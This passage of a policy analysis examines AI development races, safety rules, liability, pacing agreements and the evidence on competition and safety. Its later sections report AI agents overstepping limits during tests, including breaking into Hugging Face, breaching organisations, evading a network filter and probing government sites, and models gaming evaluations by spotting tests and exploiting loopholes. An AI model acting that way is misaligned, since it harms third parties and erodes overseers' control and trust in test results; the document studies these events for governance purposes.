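A developer's response to a spending threshold is probably the most useful evidence of why it supports a law. A fixed compliance cost of $5 million is 0.5 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. If the law covered only developers that spend more than $100 million on training, the start-up would avoid this cost, and the law would do little to protect larger developers from such small firms. A developer that wants relief from the race should still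 support the law with this threshold, but one that wants protection from small firms should lose interest. The test cannot distinguish these motives when the entrant is already near the frontier, because that entrant is both a new competitor and a dangerous rival in the race.

A large company may support a safety law because it wants relief from the race. It may also want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up, a motive that one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described. Support for a law that matches the company's current practice fits either motive. If the company supports a minimum standard well above that practice, this is better evidence that the race is holding it back.

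It also matters who else supports a clause, but a trailing developer can benefit from a common safety floor and still lobby for its own exemption. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the follower gains from a common floor of 0.5, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.14, but it would get about 0.3 if only the leader had to meet the floor. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Mistral, a French developer whose co-founder Cédric O, a former government official, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. His lobbying does not show that the Act was designed to shelter larger companies.

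Developers may have other reasons to ask for regulation. Some may want to protect the public, and R Street suggests that others want to shape a mild law before legislators write a harsh one. If a developer has the second motive, its support should grow when a strict bill looks likely to pass and fade when that threat disappears. Public statements are weak evidence of any of these motives, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Proposed amendments and meeting records would be better evidence.

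Even if we knew why a developer supports a law, we would not know whether the law raises welfare. A developer that wants protection from competition may support a threshold that also stops a dangerous rival from undercutting it, and a developer that sincerely wants safety may propose tests that do not make AI safer.

### Safeguards

Legislators can reduce rent-seeking by reducing what companies stand to gain from it. A law that licenses every developer that passes the required tests gives companies less to compete for than one that limits the number of licences. If the number has to be limited, an auction turns some of what companies would spend on rent-seeking into public revenue, although they would still lobby over how many licences to sell. Permanently exempting existing models would create a rent for their owners, and recognising only one company's testing method would create one for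 that company.

Other safeguards reduce companies' influence over the people who write and enforce the rules. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding research that does not depend on industry money, and involving outside groups before officials write the first draft. Without its own experts, an agency has to rely on developers to tell it how dangerous their models are. Birhane and colleagues add binding rules for contacts between government and industry, declarations of conflicts of interest, and independent audits of AI systems.

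Disclosing lobbyists' meetings would be a less burdensome safeguard, but most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency alone would do much to curb industry influence. Stricter limits on officials taking industry jobs would weaken one channel of influence, but could deprive an agency of people who understand the technology. More consultation takes time, which is a serious problem when the models change faster than the rules.

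Giving the work to private bodies, as R Street proposes, would not remove the problem. Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned that companies can also gain influence over auditors and standards bodies, which often depend on the industry for expertise. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a different one after a bad report. Legislators could reduce this pressure on auditors by having the regulator assign them and collect a fee from all developers to pay them.

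## The case for liability, shared gains and agreed pacing

A law that requires tests or audits leaves developers as eager as before to win the race. A government could reduce that eagerness by taxing risky work, making developers pay for the harm they cause, or making the winner share its gains. Developers could also reduce it by agreeing to slow down together. With these measures, regulators might need to know less about which precautions make a model safe.

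### Why danger may not slow a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players can each deploy a powerful AI at a cost of I. The AI is safe with probability π and is then worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever deployed it. The follower gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are

- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

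As in the earlier game between two developers, the expected harm, (1 − π)D, cancels out of the choice. As long as S is below one half, a player prefers to lead whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose deployment costs $8 billion, a catastrophe costs each player $100 billion, the AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and the winner takes the whole $20 billion prize. The leader then expects to lose $12 billion and the follower $20 billion. Each would rather lead than follow, although neither would lose anything if both held back. Racing players deploy once the prize exceeds $10 billion, but the leader breaks even only if it reaches $35 billion, and the two players combined break even only at $60 billion.

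If the catastrophe cost each player $200 billion, the threshold at which racing players deploy would stay at $10 billion, but the other two thresholds would rise to $60 billion and $110 billion. A worse catastrophe therefore makes more deployments harmful without deterring racing players from any of them.

In the model, safety research can also reduce the risk over time. Suppose each year of research halves the remaining risk and the prize stays at $20 billion. Racing players would deploy after about nine months, with a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. Deployment would not benefit the two players jointly until a little over four years had passed, when the chance would be about 5 per cent.

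Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. If a player thinks its own AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 per cent, winning the race prevents $5 billion of expected harm, and the player's threshold falls from $10 billion to $3.75 billion. The paper therefore predicts that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

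All this assumes that if one player waits, its rival will still deploy. If the rival would wait too, the example becomes the stag hunt described earlier. The model strongly supports changing the payoffs once players expect each other to deploy, but it doesn't rule out an agreement to wait.

### Making the leader pay

Suppose the law makes the leader pay L after a catastrophe, on top of its own damage. Only the leader pays L, so this cost does not cancel out. When the winner takes everything, the racing threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)L)/π. Setting L = 2D makes this equal to the best threshold for the two players together. In the example, liability of $200 billion raises the threshold from $10 billion to $60 billion.

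An ordinary polluter needs to pay only for the harm it does to others, because it already takes the harm to itself into account. A developer in a race expects to suffer harm whether it leads or follows, so it ignores the harm to itself as well as the harm to others, and its payment has to cover both.

A developer without a rival counts its own damage, so $200 billion of liability is too much for it. It would wait to deploy until the AI was worth $85 billion. With $100 billion of liability, it would deploy at the right threshold, $60 billion. Setting the same liability for every developer would therefore deter too little in a race or too much outside one. The paper also includes only the two players' losses. If the catastrophe cost the public another $300 billion, the right liability in a race would be $500 billion.

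No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and nobody would be left to collect damages after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption* accepts this and proposes that developers put up money before they deploy, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, which holds the money in a separate legal entity. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the money even if no disaster followed.

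This arrangement needs less money than the paper's formula suggests. In the formula, the leader pays only after a catastrophe, but a developer that skips certification is certain to lose its deposit. A certain loss of $40 billion deters as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing $200 billion. With a prize of $20 billion, a deposit of just over $8 billion would stop the race. For the largest catastrophes, the deposit would still be impractically large. If one would cost each player $10 trillion, the full deposit would be $4 trillion.

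The deposit also brings back a problem that liability was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to decide what earns a certificate. The scheme therefore works much like a safety floor with a large fine attached. The paper argues that the scheme would deter even failures that nobody survives, because a developer cannot tell in advance how bad a failure would be. This argument holds only if the tests detect the faults that lead to the worst outcomes.

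### Sharing the prize

A leader may think total dominance is worth the loss of its deposit. Giving the follower part of the prize reduces what the leader can win. In the same model, the racing threshold reaches the best level for the two players when the follower's share is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example, this share is about 42 per cent, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 30 per cent, players deploy when the prize is worth $25 billion, while at 45 per cent they wait until it is worth $100 billion. With an equal split, each would rather let the other pay the cost of deployment, so a useful system might arrive late or never. The paper argues that too much delay is the safer mistake when a catastrophe would be irreversible.

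A windfall clause shares the prize with the public instead. Before anyone wins, developers promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. Bova and colleagues add this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The winner donates a share t of its prize, and a developer considers each donated dollar worth w less than a dollar it keeps. The effect on behaviour is the same as reducing enmity from e to

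e(1 − t)/(1 − tw).

In the earlier example, with a capability gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, suppose the leader values a donated dollar at 60 cents (w = 0.4). If both developers pledge 83 per cent, effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader can choose full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and the follower's from 0.05 to 0.53.

Developers gain most from the clause when the race is most dangerous. In Bova and colleagues' typical case, two developers that do not yet know who will lead gain from pledging the entire windfall if they value a donated dollar at about 58 cents or more. With the settings of the earlier table of risks (m = 0.6 and e = 0.8), and if developers expect everyone's capability to become public, the threshold is 15 cents for two developers and about 5 cents for five.

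A clause that pledges too small a share of the windfall can deter the leader from signing. If the leader in the example values a donated dollar at 30 cents, pledging half the windfall lowers its payoff from 0.25 to 0.21, while pledging 91 per cent raises it to 0.36. If it values a donated dollar at less than 20 cents, no pledge makes it better off. A leader that is already fully safe gains nothing by signing, so the clause is hard to introduce once one developer is far ahead.

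Bova and colleagues make the clause binding only if every competitor signs, so nobody gives up profits while a rival keeps racing. They assume that the winner will keep its word, but a huge prize may also give it enough power to ignore the courts. The clause also reduces only the incentive to race, so developers would still invest too little in preventing accidents that mainly hurt the public.

### When firms can hold back together

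At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a slowdown if their rivals slowed down too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask what would make such restraint possible. In their model, each of two firms develops AI until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped.

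Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 per cent a year, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent a year. If its rival has stopped, the firm will stop too, because the 50 per cent risk outweighs the 30 per cent growth. If each firm sees immediately what the other does, either can stop first and expect the other to follow, so neither keeps racing. If the risk were below 30 per cent, a firm would continue even after its rival had stopped.

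News of a stop may arrive late, and until it does, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither gains by stopping alone. In the version of the model with constant growth rates and risk, this can happen only if the average delay exceeds

(h − a + b)/(ra),

where h is the risk, a and b are the effects of own and rival progress on profit, and r is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the example gives 15 years. Slow monitoring alone is therefore a weak explanation for racing here, largely because firms that stop in time keep their profits forever. When news travels faster, both firms eventually stop, but each may hold out for a while in the hope that the other will stop first.

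Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival will never stop. Two firms could agree to stop on the same date, but each would be tempted to keep going until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. Faster news makes checking easier and so undermines the agreement. But it also makes stopping first safer, because a trustworthy rival will follow sooner.

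Suppose each firm in the example sees only a one-in-six chance that its rival is willing to stop. By the paper's formulas, a common stopping date works if news takes more than about three years to arrive on average, and stopping first works if it takes less than about a year and a half. Between those delays, both firms race. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore lead to a race that a larger improvement would prevent.

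*Cooperating against Catastrophe* changes two of these assumptions. It assumes that firms can slow down and speed up again, and that a pause does not remove the danger from AI that is already too capable. In the model, safety research steadily raises the safe level of capability, and disaster is possible only above that level. Pacing means letting capability grow no faster than the safe level does.

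Suppose safety research raises the safe level at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each makes an extra half-year of progress a year, which raises its profits by 2.5 per cent a year (half the difference between 30 and 25). If the risk above the safe level is below 2.5 per cent, neither firm will pace. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 15 per cent a year in profits (half of 30). If the risk is between 2.5 and 15 per cent, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 15 per cent, racing is no longer stable if both firms can see each other's progress, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing.

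Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the safe level rose at 80 per cent of top speed, the two limits would fall to 1 and 6 per cent, because developers would gain less by exceeding that level.

Firms usually see only the models a rival has released. In the last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can race in secret until its new models come out, and by then its rival cannot catch up. The table applies the paper's formula to the example, again with a discount rate of 10 per cent.

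| Yearly risk above the safe level | Longest time that work can stay hidden if pacing is to hold |
|---|---|
| 2% | Pacing never holds |
| 3% | About 6 months |
| 5% | About 2.6 years |
| 10% | About 8.9 years |
| 15% or more | Any length of time |

If every rate in the example were ten times higher, these times would be ten times shorter, so 6 months would become about 19 days. Racing also remains an equilibrium whenever firms can hide their work. Openness therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

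### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support.

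According to the news agency ANI in September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a reason to start with outside evaluators, since their reports on unreleased models shorten the time a company can race in secret. In the example, this changes the outcome only when the yearly risk is between 2.5 and 15 per cent. The evaluators also have to tell rivals, or someone who can respond, that a company has sped up, so a confidential report to the company's own board would not help.

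The White House Accord's controls and audits, and the board committee that the Associated Press reported in September 2026, may make each company safer. But they do not set a common pace, so a signatory still falls behind its competitors if it waits. The Accord is also voluntary, and companies can withdraw voluntary promises. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

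On October 7, 2026, the evaluator pledges were less than a month old and the Accord was eight days old, so it was too early to judge either by its results. Amodei's second and third steps would do more to end the race, but both need agreements between rivals and some penalty for breaking them.

### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers agree to delay their next models by six months, their customers go without better products for those six months, just as they would under an agreement to restrict supply. A concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the association's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

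Legal suspicion of agreements between firms to slow down is reasonable. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's profit rises when both firms advance equally. If instead a firm's own progress raised its profit by 25 per cent and its rival's progress lowered it by 30 per cent, both firms would gain by freezing even a perfectly safe technology, because progress would mainly benefit their customers. A regulator could not tell from the firms' enthusiasm for slowing down whether they feared a disaster or wanted to compete less.

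Developers can avoid some of this problem by acting independently. A company that admits evaluators and sets its own pace has made no agreement with a rival, and in the model pacing can continue because each firm responds to what it sees the other do. An explicit limit is legally safer if a government sets it, or if a legislature exempts a supervised agreement from antitrust law. The exemption would need to cover only the pace of dangerous research, because extending it to prices or customers would create a rent that firms would find worth lobbying for.

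Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that companies could break antitrust law even by sharing safety research directly with each other, and suggests that a government or private body could act as an intermediary.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball would have the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who choose to join. Certification would protect a developer from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or loss) over what customers do with its models. The developer would still be liable for its own failures, for instance if a model escaped from a test and defrauded people. Several bodies would compete, so the government could compare different approaches.

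Ball would use this protection to reward safety, whereas *Strategic Preemption* would increase liability. Ball argues that electricity and telephone providers are not liable for their customers' crimes, and that almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable. Courts award very different sums for similar harms, and only about half of the money reaches the victims, compared with about 85 per cent under the US vaccine injury scheme. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. If Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built partly on Anthropic's models, had harmed someone, Ball expects that Anthropic would have been the easiest target.

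These are good reasons to doubt that lawsuits alone would lead developers to invest the right amount in safety. But protection from lawsuits removes an incentive to do more than the certificate requires. In the earlier testing example, the first month of tests costs a developer $10 million and saves it $12 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If $8 million of that saving comes from misuse claims, a certified developer saves only $4 million by testing, so unless the certificate required that month, it would skip it even without a rival. If the certificate required both months, society would gain $50 million compared with a race in which the developer skipped both.

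Developers could favour the most lenient private certifying body, just as they could change auditors after a bad report. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but they rely on the government being able to recognise weak certification. That takes much of the expertise he doubts a central regulator would have.

Developers also have to want to join the scheme. Two months of tests cost each developer $20 million if its rival joins too, but $70 million if the rival stays out and gains ground. Protection from misuse claims is worth that much only to a developer that expects large claims without it. The scheme would therefore attract few developers where courts rarely held them responsible for misuse.

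## Evidence on whether competition reduces safety in practice

Models of racing predict that a developer with close rivals spends less on safety than it otherwise would. The larger that effect is, the more distortion there is for a safety rule to correct, and the less the rule's side effects matter by comparison. The evidence consists of what developers have done, the reasons they have given, and experiments in which people or language models play a simple racing game.

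Developers' conduct is hard to interpret. A company that shortens its tests may have given in to competition or found a faster method, and one that adds safeguards may have done so because it built a more dangerous model. Ideally, we would compare the same developer's precautions under strong and weak competition.

### Safeguards and testing across the industry

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review research on the most capable AI systems with guidance from more than 100 experts. They conclude that AI systems are improving quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments therefore face a dilemma, because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for firm evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. A single fast-moving developer could create the same dilemma, so the dilemma does not show that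 competition is to blame.

Bengio and colleagues also report changes that a simple race to the bottom would not produce. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Competition may have helped spread such frameworks. Anthropic published its own in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, as Anthropic (2026) notes.

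But most of these efforts are still voluntary, and testing before release has become less reliable. Models can more often tell a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore spend the same amount on testing and get less safety from it, even if competition had not changed.

Slow safety tests can also fall behind new model releases. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to help judge its models' biological risks, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This is direct evidence of the lag, but not evidence that competition causes it.

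Figures on testing schedules can also mislead. In October 2024, Anthropic reported in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. We can't tell from the number of months alone whether the longer interval meant less testing or better testing.

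### Anthropic's pause pledge

The clearest statement that competition limits a developer's precautions comes from Anthropic. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment and separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to stop states from stealing its models became a recommendation.

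Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive gave TIME a similar reason, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considers competitive pressure an oversimplified but not wrong explanation.

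This is the same reasoning as in the race models, and it comes from a leading developer. But Anthropic adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which it reports having put in place alone at reasonable cost. The change is therefore evidence that Anthropic expects competition to reduce future precautions, but it does not show that competition had already reduced precautions.

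Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and it saw little political support for safety regulation. Some future safeguards might also have been impossible for any company to implement alone, even one without rivals. The research organisation RAND judged its highest security standard "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

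The timing suggests another motive. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write a detailed safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that the model had. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the commitment to write the case. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that burdensome requirements had given Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. A company might want to escape a burdensome promise even without rivals, although rivals make any delay from keeping it more damaging.

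The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund note that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency involving a reckless rival. The second, from October 2024, let it do so whenever a rival was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, likewise wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The rewrite therefore lowered Anthropic's starting point from strong precautions, which it could weaken if rivals' precautions lagged behind, to fewer precautions, which it will add to if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

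Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if they cost about the same, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. If Anthropic keeps these promises, a safety floor that makes its rivals safer could make Anthropic safer as well. Dependence on rivals can also reduce safety, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

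### Pauses and a shelved release

In the summer of 2026, developers slowed down several times despite competition from rivals. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had also held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

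Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It took these steps six months after dropping its promise to pause, so written pledges are a poor measure of what a developer will do.

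OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a network filter on September 20, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

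OpenAI's rivals continued to introduce new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. OpenAI therefore accepted some competitive disadvantage, which is good evidence against the view that racing developers never slow down. The disadvantage was limited because OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing on September 3.

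Judging mainly by timing, incidents and failed tests explain these pauses better than weak competition does.

| Decision in 2026 | Likeliest immediate cause | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge (February) | Expected competition | Unclear thresholds, costly future safeguards, little prospect of regulation |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | The attack on Hugging Face | Public pressure, fear of regulation |
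| Anthropic pauses some tests and training (August) | Breaches of three organisations | Public pressure, OpenAI's example |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | Agents evading controls | Federal and Senate investigations |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal tests | The same investigations, risk to customers |

The effects of public pressure and expected regulation are hard to separate from those of the incidents. Axios reported in September 2026 that a senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and that the Federal Trade Commission had begun examining AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its authority would harm the customers who use it.

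Racing can still greatly distort a developer's safety investment even if the developer pauses after an incident. In the earlier testing example, a racing developer skips both months of tests, and society loses a net $50 million. Suppose its next model is three times as dangerous, and an incident reveals this. The first month of tests would now save the developer $36 million, while a month of delay costs it $35 million, so it tests for a month. The second month would save it only $27 million, so it skips that month, and society loses a net $80 million, more than the $50 million it lost before.

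The incidents also suggest that more testing does not always improve safety. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches all happened during tests. A rule that required more tests of hacking ability without secure places to run them could increase the harm it was meant to prevent.

### An experiment with people

An experiment can control conditions that vary together in companies' records. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 online participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against another. In each round, each player chose either a safe move, worth one step of progress, or an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps and a higher immediate income. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points,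 worth £2.

Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe moves 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference.

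One possible reason is that raising the maximum risk hardly reduces the incentive to play unsafe once. In a nine-round race, a player who makes a single unsafe move against an opponent who always plays safe wins and runs only a ninth of the maximum risk. That player expects about 103 points when the maximum is 60 per cent and 99 when it is 90, compared with 59 for always playing safe. Raising the maximum matters much more when both players always play unsafe, since each then expects 27 points at 60 per cent but only 7 at 90. Participants still played unsafe more than half the time.

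Their opponents' behaviour seemed to matter more. In one of the main regressions, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played unsafe as after a safe move. In the regression Domingos and Han planned in advance, the link was weaker and just missed the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one further behind was more likely to play unsafe next. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimates suggest a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Domingos and Han explored these patterns after their planned tests found nothing, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

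The comparison with the lowest risk level is also imperfect because Domingos and Han added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group at the 60 per cent risk level. In regressions that control for nationality, the differences between risk levels are not statistically significant.

The experiment's most important limitation is that every participant had a rival, so it cannot show whether people would have been safer without one or with a weaker one. It also includes no harm to outsiders, and a £2 prize is a poor substitute for leadership of an industry. The experiment is modest evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, but it does not show how much competition itself reduces safety.

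### The same game played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models played the game. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of unsafe moves among the seven models compared with people ranged from 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). People averaged 56 per cent. The table shows how five of the models responded to risk, with 20 players for each model at each risk level. The human figures exclude the first round.

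| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

A model of how successful strategies spread, based on Domingos and Han's, predicts that the share of unsafe moves falls from 98.0 to 1.9 per cent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent. Neither people nor the AI models in the table behaved this way, but Claude Opus 5 did switch sharply, playing unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk. The effects of a policy such as liability, which relies on developers' responses to private risk, may therefore be less predictable than simple theory suggests.

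Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 16.2 per cent of the time with three players, 26.8 per cent with four and 21.9 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so between 83.7 and 87.0 per cent of the time at all three sizes, compared with an average of 54 per cent in the first five rounds of two-player races. This comparison does not isolate the effect of more rivals, because the larger races also had different payoffs and instructions of a different length, and Pham and colleagues ran no matching two-player races.

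Instructions made a much larger difference. When Pham and colleagues replaced the most cautious description of a company's executive with the most risk-seeking one, the share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 per cent of the time. These races are weak evidence about companies, whose managers know far more about their situation and can suffer real losses.

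### The missing measurement

To measure the distortion, researchers would need comparable data on safety spending and testing before and after a change in competition. Suppose two developers each test new models for 40 days. A rival then releases a strong competitor to the first developer's main product, but not to the second's. If the first developer now tests for 28 days and the second for 35, both may have saved five days through better tools. The first developer's additional seven-day reduction is the estimated effect of competition.

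This estimate would be reliable only if the two developers' testing would otherwise have changed in the same way, and if the second developer felt little of the new pressure. To compare the days of testing, researchers would also have to know how many staff and how much computing power each developer used, which tests it ran, and whether it fixed the problems it found before release. To turn seven lost days into a wedge, they would need to estimate how much harm those days would have prevented. Gan's estimate of the contest's strength came from an assumed scenario, so it cannot replace these records.

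Researchers could use OpenAI's September pause to study what happens when competitive pressure falls. If OpenAI's rivals felt less pressure during the pause, they might have spent longer on testing. Anthropic already promises a report on its models' risks and safeguards every three to six months, but Williams and Freund note that it still largely assesses itself. They suggest that it could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. If several developers published such figures on the same basis, researchers could begin to compare safety work under different levels of pressure. Someone independent would have to check the figures, because a developer could otherwise count ordinary product testing as safety work.

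## How the number and size of developers change a rule's effect

A safety rule can change how many developers compete as well as how carefully each one works. If the cost of complying drives one developer out, the others may race less, but customers lose a supplier and the remaining firms gain market power. Whether the exit improves welfare overall depends on how many developers there are, how unequal they are, how easily others can enter, and who supplies whom.

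### Dividing the same resources among more developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a disaster when it arrives. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

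Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda gives the same reason as in the earlier deployment model, which is that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical number. A simplified model, which does not use the paper's own equations, shows one possible reason. Suppose a developer that wins causes a disaster with probability p, the share of its resources that it spends on speed. A safe win is worth 2 to the winner and nothing to its rivals, and a disaster costs every developer 1. An extra unit of speed is then worth 2 − 6p to a developer, once it counts the danger that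 the speed adds. It keeps adding speed until

2 − 6p = U,

where U is its expected payoff from staying in the race, which it gives up by winning now. The lower U is, the more it spends on speed.

When AGI arrives, each of n equal developers has an expected payoff of 2(1 − p)/n − p. If this is positive, larger budgets bring a good outcome sooner, which raises U and gives each developer less reason to hurry. If it is negative, larger budgets bring a bad outcome sooner, which lowers U and makes each developer hurry to be the one that at least has a chance of the prize. With four developers the expected payoff is zero, so budgets don't affect the danger.

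The table gives the chance of disaster when AGI arrives. If spent entirely on speed, a small budget would produce AGI in ten years on average and a large budget in one. Developers discount the future at 10 per cent a year.

| Developers | Small budget each | Large budget each | One large budget split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 26.8% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
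| 8 | 35.8% | 36.7% | 35.9% |

A limit on each developer's computing power would delay AGI in every row of the table. With eight developers it would also make AGI slightly safer, but with one or two it would make AGI more dangerous. This fits Dziuda's suggestion that governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Going from eight developers with small budgets to two with large ones cuts the danger from 35.8 to 26.8 per cent. It also shortens the average wait for AGI from about three and a half years to under two, which leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

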